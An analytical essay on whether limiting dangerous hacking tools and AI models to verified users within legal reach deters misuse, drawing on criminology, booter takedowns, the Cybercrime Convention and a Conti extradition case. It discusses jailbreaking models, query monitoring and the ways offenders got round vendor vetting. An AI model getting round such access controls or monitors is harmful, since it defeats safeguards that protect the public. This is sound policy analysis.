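# Restricting Dangerous Tools to Users the Law Can Reach: Does It Deter Misuse?

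## What it means for a user to be within reach of the law

Security firms break into their clients' networks to find weak points before criminals do. One of the best-known products sold for this work is Cobalt Strike, which imitates an advanced attacker inside a network. Its American maker, Fortra, writes that the product "aspires to differ little from the advanced threat malware it emulates", so a copy would be about as useful to a criminal as to a tester. Fortra therefore chooses its customers by checking every order for signs of deception, comparing foreign buyers with US sanctions lists, and considering where the buyer is and whether the stated use is plausible. It also puts a customer identifier in the files that a licensed copy generates.

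Suppose a company that sells a dangerous software tool receives two orders. One comes from a registered security firm in the Netherlands, which names its directors and is based in a country that extradites suspects to the United States. The other comes from a buyer who gives only an email address, offers cryptocurrency, and writes from a country that does not extradite anyone. Selling only to the first seems prudent, and some AI developers now apply a similar rule to models that help with cyberattacks. It is less clear that the rule reduces harm, because the Dutch firm might have behaved well without any threat of prosecution, and the anonymous buyer might soon find a pirated copy.

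### Basic terms

An exploit is code or a technique that uses a software flaw to gain access or control. One exploit, EternalBlue, which the US National Security Agency developed and then lost, spread the WannaCry ransomware around the world in 2017. A zero-day is a flaw unknown to the software's maker, or an exploit for one. Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, used several. Exploit brokers buy exploits and resell them. In 2019, one broker, Zerodium, advertised up to $2.5 million for a way to break into an Android phone without a click from its owner. Commercial spyware, such as Pegasus from the Israeli company NSO Group, is surveillance software that private companies sell, mostly to governments.

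An export licence is a government's permission to send a controlled product abroad. According to Softpedia's *Metasploit Licenses Now Require Extra Info from Non-US and non-Canadian Users*, the maker of the Metasploit testing tool began to review requests from abroad under US export rules, and foreign government agencies, except Canada's, needed approval from the Department of Commerce. Many exporting states coordinate such rules through the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose control lists cover intrusion software. In an extradition, one state hands over a suspect to another for trial. In 2022, Canada extradited one of its own citizens, Sebastien Vachon-Desjardins, to the United States, where a court sentenced him to 20 years in prison for ransomware attacks. Through mutual legal assistance, states obtain evidence for each other. For example, American prosecutors who want the logs of a server in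 Germany ask the German authorities to get them.

Know-your-customer checks establish who a customer is and what the customer does. Banks must carry them out to hinder money laundering and terrorist financing. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) suggests similar vetting for people who want access to a model with dual-use capabilities, who could, for example, prove their identity with government-issued ID.

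### The chain of legal reach

Legal reach is the practical ability of a cooperating state to identify, arrest and punish a person who misuses a tool. For the threat of punishment to restrain anyone, six things have to hold:

1. The supplier knows who the user is, meaning the person and not just a company name or a payment card.
2. Somebody notices the misuse.
3. An investigator can trace it to that user.
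4. A state is willing to act.
5. Police take the person into custody.
6. People who might offend know all this.

The criminologist Daniel Nagin, in *Deterrence*, describes the certainty of punishment in much the same way, as the product of a series of conditional probabilities: the chance of arrest, the chance of conviction given arrest, and so on. The multiplication matters. If each of the first five links holds four times in five, given the ones before it, the chance that a misuse ends in custody is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33%. A perfect identity check would raise that to 41%. If the user's government never lets the fifth link hold, the answer is zero, and a perfect identity check leaves it at zero. (The figures are invented; the arithmetic is general.)

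Nagin adds that the same improvement at two different stages may not necessarily deter equally. A person who is arrested can lose a job and the respect of friends, whatever sentence follows. The risk of arrest may therefore do more than the prison term to deter a penetration tester who has a career to lose.

### Exclusion and deterrence

A restriction can reduce harm through exclusion or deterrence. Exclusion means the supplier refuses the tool to would-be offenders, whether or not they fear punishment. This requires no police, and it works if the supplier sorts applicants correctly and those it rejects cannot get an equally good tool elsewhere. Deterrence means people who have been given the tool choose not to misuse it because they fear punishment, so it depends on the whole chain of enforcement.

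Writers on AI policy often conflate excluding bad actors with deterring them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls know-your-customer checks a "deterrent" because they make it harder for bad actors to gain access, which is exclusion. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which would apply such checks to large purchases of computing power, argues that verified identities and auditable records create a traceable system and that traceability discourages misuse, which is deterrence in the strict sense. Scholars of conflict between states have also long used the term broadly, counting denial as a form of deterrence, and Taylor Grossman, in *Deterrence and Accountability*, lists it beside punishment and the shaping of norms. But a supplier deciding whom to serve needs to distinguish exclusion from deterrence in the strict sense, because they fail under different conditions.

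The crackdown on Cobalt Strike shows how a fall in misuse can be mistaken for deterrence. Criminals used pirated copies of the tool for years. In March 2023 a US court allowed Microsoft, Fortra and a health-sector security group to take action against the servers behind them, and in 2024 an international police operation flagged 690 internet addresses, of which providers took down 593. The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says* reported in March 2025 that the number of unauthorised copies in use had fallen by 80% in two years. That is a large drop, even allowing for the fact that the figure comes from Fortra, which sells the tool. But the successes The Record listed were all servers, addresses or domains, and it reported no arrests. The campaign took the tool away from people who had it, but the 80% figure doesn't measure whether any of them became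 more afraid of prison, and some may have moved to another tool.

A supplier can just as easily make the reverse mistake, crediting the threat of prosecution for low misuse among its verified customers when the screening had already removed the dangerous applicants or none had applied. Criminologists faced the same problem with prisons, which can reduce crime both by deterring people and by locking offenders up. Nagin faults a generation of early studies for confounding the two effects. In *Using Sentence Enhancements to Distinguish between Deterrence and Incapacitation*, Kessler and Levitt separated them by studying laws that add years to a prison sentence an offender would have received anyway. Such a law doesn't increase the number of people in prison at first, so any immediate drop in crime must come from deterrence. They estimated that the crimes covered by such a law in California fell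 by more than 10% within a year, relative to similar crimes outside it. Other criminologists have since disputed the estimate, but a supplier could use the same design. It could tell some of its existing verified customers, and not others, that it traces their use. Since no one would be newly refused, a difference in misuse between the groups would be due to deterrence.

### Four classes of user

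How much of the chain holds depends mostly on who the user is and where they are. Criminals such as Vachon-Desjardins, who live in cooperating countries, are the ones for whom all six links can hold, though the second and third often do not.

Criminals in safe havens, where the state will neither prosecute them nor hand them over, can still pose as someone else. Chetan Nayak, the developer of Cobalt Strike's competitor Brute Ratel, also checked buyers before issuing a licence. Former members of the Conti ransomware gang got past his check by creating fake American companies, according to Vitali Kremez, head of the security firm AdvIntel, whose explanation appears in SC Media's *Novel threat simulation tool increasingly exploited by hackers*. The check had identified a company that US law could easily reach on paper, but not the people behind it, who were beyond reach.

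State operators hack for the same government that would have to arrest them. The Record reported that Microsoft found groups from Russia, China, Vietnam and Iran using cracked copies of Cobalt Strike. The threat of prosecution might keep state operators from taking holidays in countries where they could be arrested, but it will rarely stop them from hacking.

Insiders with legitimate access are in some ways the opposite case. Their names are on file and they usually live in countries with working courts, so the first and fifth links are strong. But they have already passed the check, so exclusion has failed and only deterrence or close monitoring is left. They can also give the tool to people the check would have excluded. SC Media reported Nayak as saying that the attackers in one campaign got their Brute Ratel licence through a leak by an aggrieved employee. According to the training organisation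 SANS, Nayak had been able to revoke the licence of any customer he caught misusing the program, but someone later uploaded a copy to VirusTotal, a public malware-scanning service, and a Russian-speaking group removed the licence check. After that, anyone could run it.

### How the idea reached AI policy

In *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell (2023) of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) divide a misuse into three stages, which they call the "Misuse Chain". First an actor obtains the capability, then the misuse does harm, and then society responds. Many later proposals fit this framework. At the first stage, a developer can check users against lists of scammers or sanctioned entities. At the second, a platform can take down a fake image. Punishment comes at the third stage. *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell's summary of the paper, gives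 the example of people caught generating sexual images of minors, who could lose their access and also be taken to court.

An identity check excludes users at the first of these stages and makes punishment possible at the third. For text, the paper explicitly states that the response becomes more effective and discourages further attempts if a provider can trace an output to its user when the police bring a warrant.

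Anderljung and Hazell generally prefer the later stages, because restrictions on access hit honest users too. Their score for an intervention multiplies four ratios:

(misuses ÷ legitimate uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average benefit of a use) × (share of misuses caught ÷ share of legitimate uses wrongly caught) × (effect on a misuse ÷ effect on a legitimate use)

A higher product makes a better case. Suppose a rule refuses everyone in countries that do not extradite. If 60% of would-be misusers and 10% of legitimate users live there, the third ratio is a respectable 6, but every honest researcher in those countries loses the tool. Tracing burdens honest users much less, so its fourth ratio is far better, but it only works where somebody can act on the trace. The paper accepts restrictions on access when later stages fail, and it explains American export controls on AI chips to China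 by Washington's belief that it cannot intervene after the chips arrive. The case for serving only users the law can reach rests on the same reasoning.

Ryan Greenblatt turned the idea into an operating plan in 2024, in Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*. He noted that users could "jailbreak" any existing model, meaning trick it into ignoring its safety training, and that researchers had made slow progress on preventing this. So he asked what a developer could do if jailbreaks kept working. For biology, he would remove the dangerous knowledge from the main model and offer it through a separate service, at perhaps five times the price. Customers would submit a passport, partly to make it hard to hold several accounts and partly so the state could prosecute a would-be bioterrorist. Automated monitors would check every query, and people would read the most suspicious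 ones. Anyone caught would be permanently banned, reported to the FBI and possibly sued.

The plan is attractive because it can work even with poor monitors. Suppose they catch a given dangerous query only 5% of the time, and a weapon takes 100 queries. The chance that they miss all 100 is 0.95 to the hundredth power, or about 0.6%, so the developer catches the user 99.4% of the time. But being caught matters very little to someone who can open a new account after each ban, so the plan depends heavily on verifying identity. If a customer is in a safe haven, the passport still lets the developer enforce the ban, though a referral to the FBI may achieve nothing.

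Greenblatt was less hopeful about identity checks for cybercrime. Thousands of people already hack for a living, so he expected AI to do damage by making their labour cheaper across a very large number of queries. Keeping the damage under $100 million might then mean keeping criminal queries below 100,000 in total, a far looser target than in biology. But he thought the main model would inevitably be capable of cybercrime, and that a developer might be unable to demand passports from everyone who used it. Without passport checks, bans and prosecutions are both less effective. As a fallback, he suggested estimating the damage and introducing identity checks if it passed a threshold. IAPS's *Asymmetry by Design* has since proposed the kind of separate tier he thought impracticable, with the riskiest cyber functions reserved for selected defenders. Trusted access schemes put a version of this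 into practice.

The plan does nothing about open-weight models, as Greenblatt said. It also depends on misuse taking many queries. A commenter on the forum version, *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AIs*, objected that a model better than any human expert might provide something dangerous in only a few queries. If misuse takes three queries, the same monitors, which catch each one 5% of the time, would catch the user only 14% of the time. Such a model would also be a target for states, which have little reason to attack one that only matches the experts they can hire. Greenblatt agreed, but replied that AI might have transformed the world before this mattered.

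### The charge of security theatre

Bruce Schneier (2009), in *Beyond Security Theater*, uses "security theater" to mean measures that make people feel safer without making them safer. His first example is the office lobby guard who checks photo ID. He writes that nobody has explained what is gained by confirming that a visitor has photo ID.

The charge against restricting tools in this way is that the most damaging attackers work for states or live in safe havens, where they won't be arrested however well their identities are documented. They can also avoid applying under their own names by using front companies, leaked licences or cracked copies. On this view, nearly all the people who do submit a passport never meant any harm, so the threat of prosecution mostly reaches people who don't need deterring, and their low rate of misuse is then mistaken for proof that the scheme works. Honest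 researchers in countries outside the law's reach lose access. A supplier that trusts its own checks may also release a tool it would otherwise have withheld, in which case the scheme adds to the harm.

Expert opinion offers the critics some indirect support. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) surveyed 24 American specialists in early 2025, who placed government-imposed restrictions on actors among the least promising of 11 kinds of measure. But the survey was about incentives for AI developers and barely covered how a company chooses its customers.

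The charge is mostly right about deterring state operators and people in safe havens, but it is weaker on the other two classes. Schneier's own list of defences that work begins with intelligence and investigation. A lobby guard contributes to neither, because he keeps no record that anyone will use. Fortra, by contrast, puts an identifier into its customers' files, so an investigator who finds such a file on a victim's network has a lead to a named licence holder. If the lead points to an employee in Rotterdam who lent out the firm's copy, the Dutch police can pursue that person.

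## How the risk of punishment affects computer crime

The risk of being caught by Dutch police prevents misuse only if the employee in Rotterdam thinks about it before lending out the firm's copy. Economists have a simple model of that decision, and criminologists have spent decades testing it, mostly on theft, violence and unpaid fines. There is less evidence on computer crime, and most of it concerns one cheap offence, the denial-of-service attack, in which someone floods a website or home connection with so much traffic that it stops working.

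### Becker's model

The economist Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, treated offenders as people who weigh costs against benefits much as everyone else does. In the simplest version of his model, a person offends when

g > p × c

where g is the gain from the offence, p is the probability of punishment and c is what the punishment would cost that person. Suppose someone could sell stolen data for $5,000 and would regard a conviction as a loss of $200,000, counting the ruined career as well as the time in prison. At a 2% risk of conviction the expected punishment is $4,000, so the theft pays. At 3% it is $6,000, and the theft doesn't.

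A fuller version allows for attitudes to risk. It compares the utility of staying honest, U(W), where W is the person's present wealth, with the expected utility of offending:

p × U(W + g − c) + (1 − p) × U(W + g)

If utility rises in proportion to money, this reduces to the simple rule, in which only the product of the chance of conviction (p) and the penalty (c) matters. A state can then halve the chance of conviction and keep the same deterrent effect by doubling the penalty. Catching people is expensive and fines are cheap, so the model seems to imply that the state should catch few offenders and punish them very heavily. Becker also showed that if offenders respond more to a change in the chance of conviction than to an equal proportional change in the penalty, the model implies that they enjoy risk.

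### Certainty before severity

Later research supports the idea that punishment can deter, but offers little evidence that a heavy penalty makes up for a small chance of being caught. Nagin concludes from his reviews that the certainty of being caught deters people, and that the severity of the punishment matters much less.

He singles out five studies of the threat of prison as convincing, and three of them found little or no effect. Raphael and Ludwig studied Richmond, Virginia, where felons who committed gun crimes began to face far longer federal sentences, and found no apparent effect on gun killings. Lee and McCrary looked for a sudden drop in offending at 18, when Florida starts trying people in adult courts, and found almost none. Hjalmarsson used survey data on young men. Once they reached the age of majority, they thought a jail term for car theft was 5.2 percentage points more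 likely, but she found no convincing change in the crimes they admitted to.

The remaining two studies did find deterrence, at very different costs. Helland and Tabarrok examined California's "three strikes" law, which imposes 25 years or more for a third serious felony. People with two strikes had arrest rates about 20% lower than similar people who had stood trial for a second strike but were convicted of a lesser offence. The cost of the extra imprisonment probably far exceeded the benefit. Weisburd, Einat and Kowalski ran a randomised trial on people who owed court fines and found that the threat of even a short time in jail was a powerful incentive to pay. A court knows who owes it money and whether they have paid, so hardly anyone could expect to go unnoticed. A customer who has shown a passport to a supplier that logs every query is in a somewhat similar position.

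Nagin interprets these results to mean that the first months of a sentence deter crime, but adding a year to an already long sentence deters little more. Kessler and Levitt, however, estimate that longer sentences quickly cut crime in California, so severity may have some effect. But according to a US National Institute of Justice bulletin summarising Nagin's work, even draconian punishment is an ineffective deterrent if criminals see only a slim chance of being caught. In Becker's model, a large enough penalty always makes up for a small chance of punishment, but real people may act as if that chance were zero.

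The deterrent effect of swift punishment is less settled. A paper on perceived risk from the research company NSI (2024) ranks certainty first, speed second and severity last as deterrents. Nagin is more doubtful about speed, since a rational person might well prefer to get a prison term over with. If NSI is right, computer crime is hard to deter even where states cooperate, because extradition can take years.

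All these studies concern what people believe about their risk, and hackers' beliefs vary widely. Hui, Kim and Wang (2017), in *Cybercrime Deterrence and International Legislation*, collected posts from a hacker forum, most of them written between 2008 and 2011. One contributor put the chance that police would come for a hacker at 10–20% in the United States and 40–50% in Europe. Another, answering a question about Swiss law, wrote, "No one ever gets caught so it doesn't matter." If a supplier improves its tracing but tells nobody, it may raise the true risk without deterring anyone. Merely appearing to trace users may deter some of them until they learn the truth.

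### Why identity and custody multiply

An example with assumed numbers shows what verified identity can add. Suppose somebody notices half of all misuses of a tool, investigators trace a fifth of those to a person, police get 60% of the people they have traced into custody, and courts convict 90% of those. The chance that a misuse ends in conviction is

0.5 × 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 5.4%

Suspects in a safe haven might end up in custody only 5% of the time, for example when they take a holiday abroad. The chance of conviction is then 0.45%. If the supplier verified its customers, investigators could trace 80% of the misuses that come to light instead of 20%.

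| Chance of conviction per misuse (assumed numbers) | Cooperating country | Safe haven |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous users (attribution 0.2) | 5.4% | 0.45% |
| Verified users (attribution 0.8) | 21.6% | 1.8% |

Verification quadruples the risk in both columns, but this adds 16.2 percentage points in the cooperating country and only 1.35 in the safe haven. Becker's rule gives the smallest gain worth offending for to the person who values a conviction at a loss of $200,000. Verification raises that gain from $10,800 to $43,200 in the cooperating country and from $900 to $3,600 in the safe haven, which is still less than many criminals can make from one break-in.

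Moving a user from a safe haven to a cooperating country adds about 5 points if the user is anonymous and almost 20 if the user is verified. Verifying users and being able to arrest them each add more when the other is present. A supplier therefore gains little deterrence by collecting passports from people no one can arrest, or by selling anonymously in countries with excellent police.

Repeated misuse raises the risk of conviction, but more for some users than others. If each misuse carried a separate 5.4% chance of conviction, someone who committed 20 would face a 67% chance of at least one conviction. For an anonymous user in a safe haven, the figure is about 9%, and even that is an overestimate, because a government that shields a person after the first offence will probably still do so after the twentieth.

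The calculation leaves out punishments that don't require police, such as a supplier closing the user's account and warning other suppliers. With verified users, half of misuses are discovered and investigators trace 80% of those, so 40% lead to a named person, wherever that person lives. Losing access may be a serious setback for a professional in a safe haven, but it has almost no effect on a criminal with a stolen passport.

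### What the Convention on Cybercrime changed

Hui, Kim and Wang's study of the Convention on Cybercrime is the most direct test of whether cooperation between states deters computer crime. The Council of Europe opened this treaty for signature in 2001, and its members agree to outlaw offences such as hacking and to help each other collect evidence. The study covered denial-of-service attacks in 106 countries on 177 days between 2004 and 2008. According to a summary by HKUST (2017), the Hong Kong university where Hui works, 23 of these countries had joined the convention, and 12 of those had made reservations exempting them from particular duties.

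Enforcing the Convention was associated with a fall of at least 11.8% in attacks. Attacks fell by up to 68.7% in countries that enforced it without reservations, but there was no such fall in countries with reservations on international cooperation. The treaty lets a state ask another to preserve stored computer data, such as connection logs, before a provider deletes them. States that opted out of this duty had more attacks, other things being equal. This fits the chain of legal reach, because investigators can't trace an attack to anyone without the logs. It also fits the advice on the hacker forum, where one contributor explained that police "won't be able to subpoena the IP records" if an attacker routes traffic through an uncooperative country.

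Hui and colleagues recorded attacks by the victims' location, counting the attacked internet addresses in each country relative to the number of computers connected there. They couldn't tell where the attackers were, because the attackers had forged the source addresses of their traffic. A fall in France therefore means that fewer machines in France were attacked, not necessarily that people living there launched fewer attacks. The most likely explanation is that attackers anywhere avoided victims whose police could call on many other states for help.

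The statistical design is fairly strong for this kind of question. The model compares each country with itself over time, removes effects shared by all countries on a given day, allows each country its own trend, and controls for domestic cybercrime laws, income and unemployment. In a separate check, the researchers compared countries that began enforcing in 2006 with countries that never did, before and after that year. The coefficient from this check corresponds to a fall of about 44%.

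The estimated effect also grew with each year of enforcement. Converted into percentages, the falls were 19%, 24%, 38% and 67%. Deterrence might grow like this as police learn to use a treaty and hackers hear about cases. But only countries that joined early could reach a fourth year before the data ended, so the last figure comes from a small and possibly unusual group. When the researchers split the effect by calendar year, enforcing countries had about 28% more victims than expected in 2004, showed no clear difference in 2005, and had fewer only from 2006.

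States choose when to join the Convention, and a government that ratifies it may also be hiring cyber police and tightening network security in the same years. The model can't fully separate the effects of these measures from the effect of the treaty.

The second weakness is displacement. HKUST reports that attacks on non-enforcing countries rose because of spillovers, and in one of the models the rise was larger for countries whose networks had more connections to enforcing countries. Displacement raises a question of fairness, and it also distorts the measured effect. For example, suppose two countries have 100 attacks each and one joins the Convention. If it then has twelve fewer attacks, but six of those move to the other country, the gap between the two is 18 even though the world has only six fewer attacks. A study that compares joiners with non-joiners can thus report a large effect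 when most of the harm has moved to other countries.

An earlier paper by two of the same researchers is closer to what a supplier would want to know, because it concerns the countries attacks come from. Wang and Kim (2009), in *Cyber Attacks*, used data on 62 countries from 2003 to 2007 and estimated that joining the Convention reduced attacks originating in a country by between 15.8% and 24.8%. This does not quite measure the behavior of people in that country, because an attack may appear to originate wherever the attacker has hijacked a computer.

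### Takedowns of attack-for-hire sites

Anyone with a few dollars can rent a denial-of-service attack from a website called a "booter" or "stresser". Most customers want to disconnect an opponent from an online game, and some schoolchildren have used booters to disrupt online exams, though the operators usually claim that they help customers test their own servers. Police forces have repeatedly seized these sites since 2018, and researchers have measured the effects.

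In many of these attacks, the booter sends small requests to badly configured servers around the internet, with the victim's address forged as the return address. The servers then send much larger replies to the victim. Researchers can measure these attacks by setting up decoy servers, called honeypots, that look like servers a booter could use. The honeypots record the victim's address and pass no traffic on, so here too the data show who was attacked but not who ordered the attack.

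*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) covers the largest campaign against booters up to that time. In December 2022 the FBI seized 49 web addresses belonging to 48 leading booters, about half of those in operation, while prosecutors charged six people in the United States and British police arrested an 18-year-old. In May 2023 the authorities seized 13 more addresses belonging to 11 booters, nine of which had come back after losing an address in the first wave.

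Vu and colleagues report that the first wave of seizures cut attacks worldwide by 20–40%, though the coefficients in their four datasets imply anything from 13%, in the attack counts that booters publish about themselves, to 43%, in one set of honeypots. Attacks recovered within about six weeks, and in one dataset they rose above their old level. The second wave had no clear effect in any of the four datasets. Even the estimate for the first wave may be too high, because attacks often dip around Christmas. Two of the datasets show a significant dip at Christmas 2021, when there was no takedown. The researchers therefore treat their estimate as an upper bound on the seizures' effect.

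Of the 48 booters seized in the first wave, 25 returned, half of them within 19 hours and usually under almost the same name. All 11 seized in the second wave returned. The revived sites drew 80–90% fewer visits than the originals, so the seizures did lasting damage to particular businesses, but not to the trade as a whole. The two biggest booters, which accounted for more than half of the attacks that booters reported, survived both waves, and the recovery came from small new services. Users who lost one supplier could easily find another, and a quarter of the internet addresses that reached the seized sites tried more than one of them.

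The booter takedowns worked mostly by exclusion, as with Cobalt Strike, since the police took the service away from people who wanted it. There are also some signs of fear. The British National Crime Agency (NCA) had set up fake booters and told visitors who registered that they were dealing with the police. Forum users warned each other about the trap, and the belief that booters are legal became much rarer than five years earlier. Some operators left the business, and *Taking Down Booters*, a later post on the Cambridge security blog Light Blue Touchpaper, mentions a few who openly feared arrest. Yet the number of attacks recovered while the sense of risk was still rising, which suggests that the people who were frightened had not been doing most of the attacking, or that newcomers replaced them.

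The visitors to the seized sites were also easy to trace. Only about 2% of visits came through a public proxy, a relay that hides the user's address, and none came through Tor, the best-known anonymity network. Police could have identified many of the visitors but generally chose not to prosecute them, because they believed most were minors for whom a warning was more suitable. The risk of punishment therefore stayed close to zero, even though visitors were easy to identify.

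The earlier takedown, in December 2018, had a similar effect. In *DDoS Hide & Seek*, Kopp, Santanna and colleagues (2019) measured traffic at a major internet exchange and two service providers after the FBI seized 15 sites, and found only a temporary reduction. In 2018, however, the displaced customers moved to a single large booter outside the United States, which soon accounted for more than 60% of the attacks that booters reported.

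### Arrests and sentences

Arrests had less effect than seizures in this market, though they should have had more if certainty of capture is what deters. Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2021), in *Influence, infrastructure, and recentering cybercrime policing*, counted 45 arrests in five campaigns between 2016 and early 2019. Three of the campaigns, with 38 of the arrests, made no statistically significant difference to the number of attacks. Widely reported sentences had no consistent effect either. The length of the sentence made no visible difference, as Nagin's reading of the evidence would predict.

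The exceptions involved the loss of a large service. After Dutch police had the four people behind Webstresser arrested, attacks fell by 25% for two weeks. Webstresser was then the most popular booter, and many smaller ones resold its capacity, so the fall may reflect lost capacity more than fear of punishment. Attacks on the Netherlands rose by 144% in the same two weeks, probably in protest. Attacks on Russia did not fall significantly.

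Online games tend to match players with others in their own country, so Collier and colleagues treat the victim's country as a rough guide to the attacker's. On that assumption, the effects of arrests stayed mostly within countries that have extradition relationships with the arresting state. The December 2018 operation, which combined seizures with three arrests, cut attacks on the United States by 49% and on Britain by 41%, but attacks on Russia did not change significantly. Booter operators outside the United States and Europe also told the researchers that they felt fairly safe. Users everywhere thought, largely correctly, that they were too unimportant for the FBI to pursue.

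The people who did respond to the threat of punishment were the administrators who kept the servers running. Their work is tedious, few people can do it, and many booters depend on the same handful of administrators. Several quit after December 2018, and one told the interviewers that the risk was no longer worth it for such dull work. In Becker's terms, the gain was small, so a modest rise in expected punishment was enough to make them quit. Their departures also broke other booters that had rented capacity from them. Deterring one such administrator can therefore reduce crime more than arresting many customers.

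### Adverts and warning banners

Warnings are a purer test of deterrence, because they take nothing away from anyone. Between December 2017 and June 2018, the NCA spent a few thousand pounds on Google adverts that appeared when people in Britain aged 16 to 24 searched for booters. The adverts told them that denial-of-service attacks are illegal. Attacks on British targets had been growing steadily, but they almost stopped growing during the campaign, while attacks on the United States kept rising. Collier and colleagues suggest that the adverts worked on newcomers, since regular customers don't need to search. The apparent effect vanished soon after the adverts stopped.

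Other European police forces copied the ad campaigns, with weaker results. Moneva and Leukfeldt (2023), in *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks*, evaluated seven campaigns run in six countries during 2021 and early 2022, two in the Netherlands and one each in Denmark, Finland, Norway, Portugal and Sweden. They used honeypot records of about two million attacks and compared the change in attacks in each country with the change in similar countries that ran no adverts. Five campaigns had no significant effect. Attacks fell by 36.1% during the Portuguese campaign and rose by 29.6% during the second Dutch one.

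Both figures are weak evidence. Even if none of the campaigns had any effect, seven independent tests at the 5% threshold would produce at least one significant result about 30% of the time. The null results are weak evidence too. The Danish estimate was a fall of 26.9%, which would be a large effect for search adverts, but the data were too noisy to distinguish it from zero. The researchers also had to drop comparison countries whose earlier trends didn't match, which left only three or four for each campaign.

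Differences between the campaigns might explain why the British result didn't repeat. All the NCA's adverts threatened legal consequences, whereas some of the later ones appealed to the feelings of other gamers. The NCA was also visiting young suspects at home and running workshops for them, and Moneva and Leukfeldt think these visits may have caused some or all of the British effect. A home visit shows a teenager that the authorities know his name, which an advert can't do. If so, the British result is stronger evidence for identifying suspects personally than for publicity.

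Experimenters have also tried warning banners on honeypots, which are computers deliberately left open to intruders. Moneva and Leukfeldt summarise the results as mixed. In experiments by Maimon, Wilson, Vetterl and others, a banner that threatened legal consequences didn't reduce the number of break-ins or return visits, although in two of them intruders left sooner. Critics object that many of the intruders may have been automated programs, which a banner can't deter. Prichard and colleagues showed warnings to people trying to visit a website offering barely legal pornography, a group closer to ordinary internet users than to hackers. Some of the messages halved the number who went on to the site.

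### From cheap attacks to organised crime and espionage

The typical booter customer is young, spends perhaps $20 a month, makes little effort to hide, and may not know that the attack is a crime. Ransomware gangs differ in all these ways, and most of the differences make them harder to deter. A warning can correct a teenager's belief that booters are legal, but a gang that extorts hospitals already knows it is breaking the law. Ransomware gangs also stand to gain more money. At the 21.6% risk assumed above for a verified user in a cooperating country, deterring a $1 million extortion would require a punishment as bad for that person as losing more than $4.6 million. At the 1.8% risk in a safe haven, the equivalent loss would have to be more than $55 million.

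The effect of seizures also depends on how committed the operators are. The first wave drove out about half the booters it hit, while the second, which mainly hit booters that had already come back once, drove out none. Professional criminals presumably resemble the second group. Vu and colleagues mention that the ransomware group LockBit resurfaced a week after an international operation against it. The supply of attack capacity has also grown. Akamai, an internet infrastructure company, helped US authorities disrupt two networks of hijacked devices that had become a leading threat in 2025 and 2026. It puts their size at between one and four million devices.

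However, police pursue ransomware gangs for years while largely ignoring booter customers, so the state is far more willing to act against a serious offender in a cooperating country. Arrests failed to frighten teenagers who thought themselves too small to matter, but that is weak evidence of how a penetration tester in Rotterdam would react to a real investigation. The two groups are also not wholly separate. The Hacker News (2026) reported a warning from Europol, the European police agency, that skilled and well-resourced attackers may use booters too. Organised groups also need people to do dull, poorly paid work on their servers. Some of these workers may live where police can arrest them, and may quit as readily as the booter administrators did.

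None of these studies observed people who had proved their identity to a supplier before receiving a tool. The court-fine trial is closest in logic, but courts can see when a fine goes unpaid, while a careful insider would expect to hide misuse. Any estimate of deterrence among verified customers therefore has to rely on cases that are only partly similar.

This research provides little evidence about espionage. The Convention on Cybercrime helps governments pursue criminals they all want to catch, so even the largest effects that Hui and colleagues measured give no reason to expect that an intelligence officer working for one of those governments would be deterred.

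## Which offenders can be arrested

Ordinary criminals, unlike spies, usually have no government to protect them, yet few go to prison. Whether police can arrest a particular hacker depends on the hacker's citizenship and travel, who holds the evidence, and whether the governments involved still cooperate.

### From an intrusion to a prison sentence

The case of Oleksii Lytvynenko, a Ukrainian lawyer, went through every stage of a cross-border prosecution. He joined the Conti ransomware gang in September 2021. Conti attacked more than 1,000 victims, and the FBI estimates it had collected over $150 million in ransoms by January 2022. On 10 September 2026 a US court sentenced Lytvynenko to four years in prison, according to the US Department of Justice's *Ukrainian National Sentenced to Four Years in Prison for Wire Fraud Conspiracy* (2026).

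Investigators first need evidence, and foreign companies often hold it. The FBI can serve a search warrant on an American company, but it usually needs mutual legal assistance to get evidence from a foreign one, which can take so long that the company has already deleted its logs. The FBI avoided this problem with Lytvynenko because he used Google. According to Irish Legal News' *High Court*, someone uploaded a malicious file to a service that tests malware against antivirus programs, and the email address they used led the FBI to his Google account. The account contained hacking tools and data stolen from Conti's victims.

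The FBI then had to show that the owner of the account worked for the gang. It traced Bitcoin payments on the public blockchain and found that Lytvynenko had received money from Conti members around the time of the attacks on six of those victims.

Magennis's *Ukrainian lawyer loses appeal against extradition to US over ransomware conspiracy charges* reports that a grand jury in Tennessee indicted him on 22 May 2023. An indictment requires much weaker proof than a conviction and doesn't require the suspect to be present, so prosecutors can indict people who may never appear in court. On 8 June the US embassy in Dublin asked Ireland to extradite him, and Irish police arrested him in July. He was asleep beside an open laptop running Cobalt Strike, according to CyberScoop's *Conti ransomware crew member sentenced to four years in prison*.

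The Irish High Court applied two main tests, and the charges passed both. The alleged conduct had to be a crime in both countries (double criminality), and it had to be serious enough, which generally means that both countries' laws allow at least a year in prison. Lytvynenko appealed, arguing that the war had kept him from gathering evidence, that his family could not follow him to the United States, and that he might later be deported to Ukraine. According to Irish Legal News' *Court of Appeal*, the judges replied that American courts could deal with any missing evidence, that extradition separates other families too, and that he could ask the United States for protection from deportation.

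His appeal failed in October 2025, and he was in US custody by the end of that month. By then he had spent 27 months in detention in Ireland. American law generally counts such detention towards a sentence, so he had probably served more than three years of his four-year sentence by the day he was sentenced.

American police could reach Lytvynenko only because he had moved. Ukraine's constitution forbids the extradition of its own citizens, so in Kyiv he would have had to fear only a Ukrainian prosecution. After the Russian invasion he joined his wife and child in Ireland, which gave him temporary protection in September 2022. The move greatly increased his legal risk, but prosecutors allege in the US Department of Justice's *Ukrainian National Extradited from Ireland in Connection with Conti Ransomware* that he was still committing cybercrime days before his arrest. Legal reach apparently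 didn't deter him, even though he was an educated professional living in a cooperating country, but one defendant can't show that it fails in general, because anyone it did deter would never have appeared in court.

### Bars to extradition, and arrests abroad

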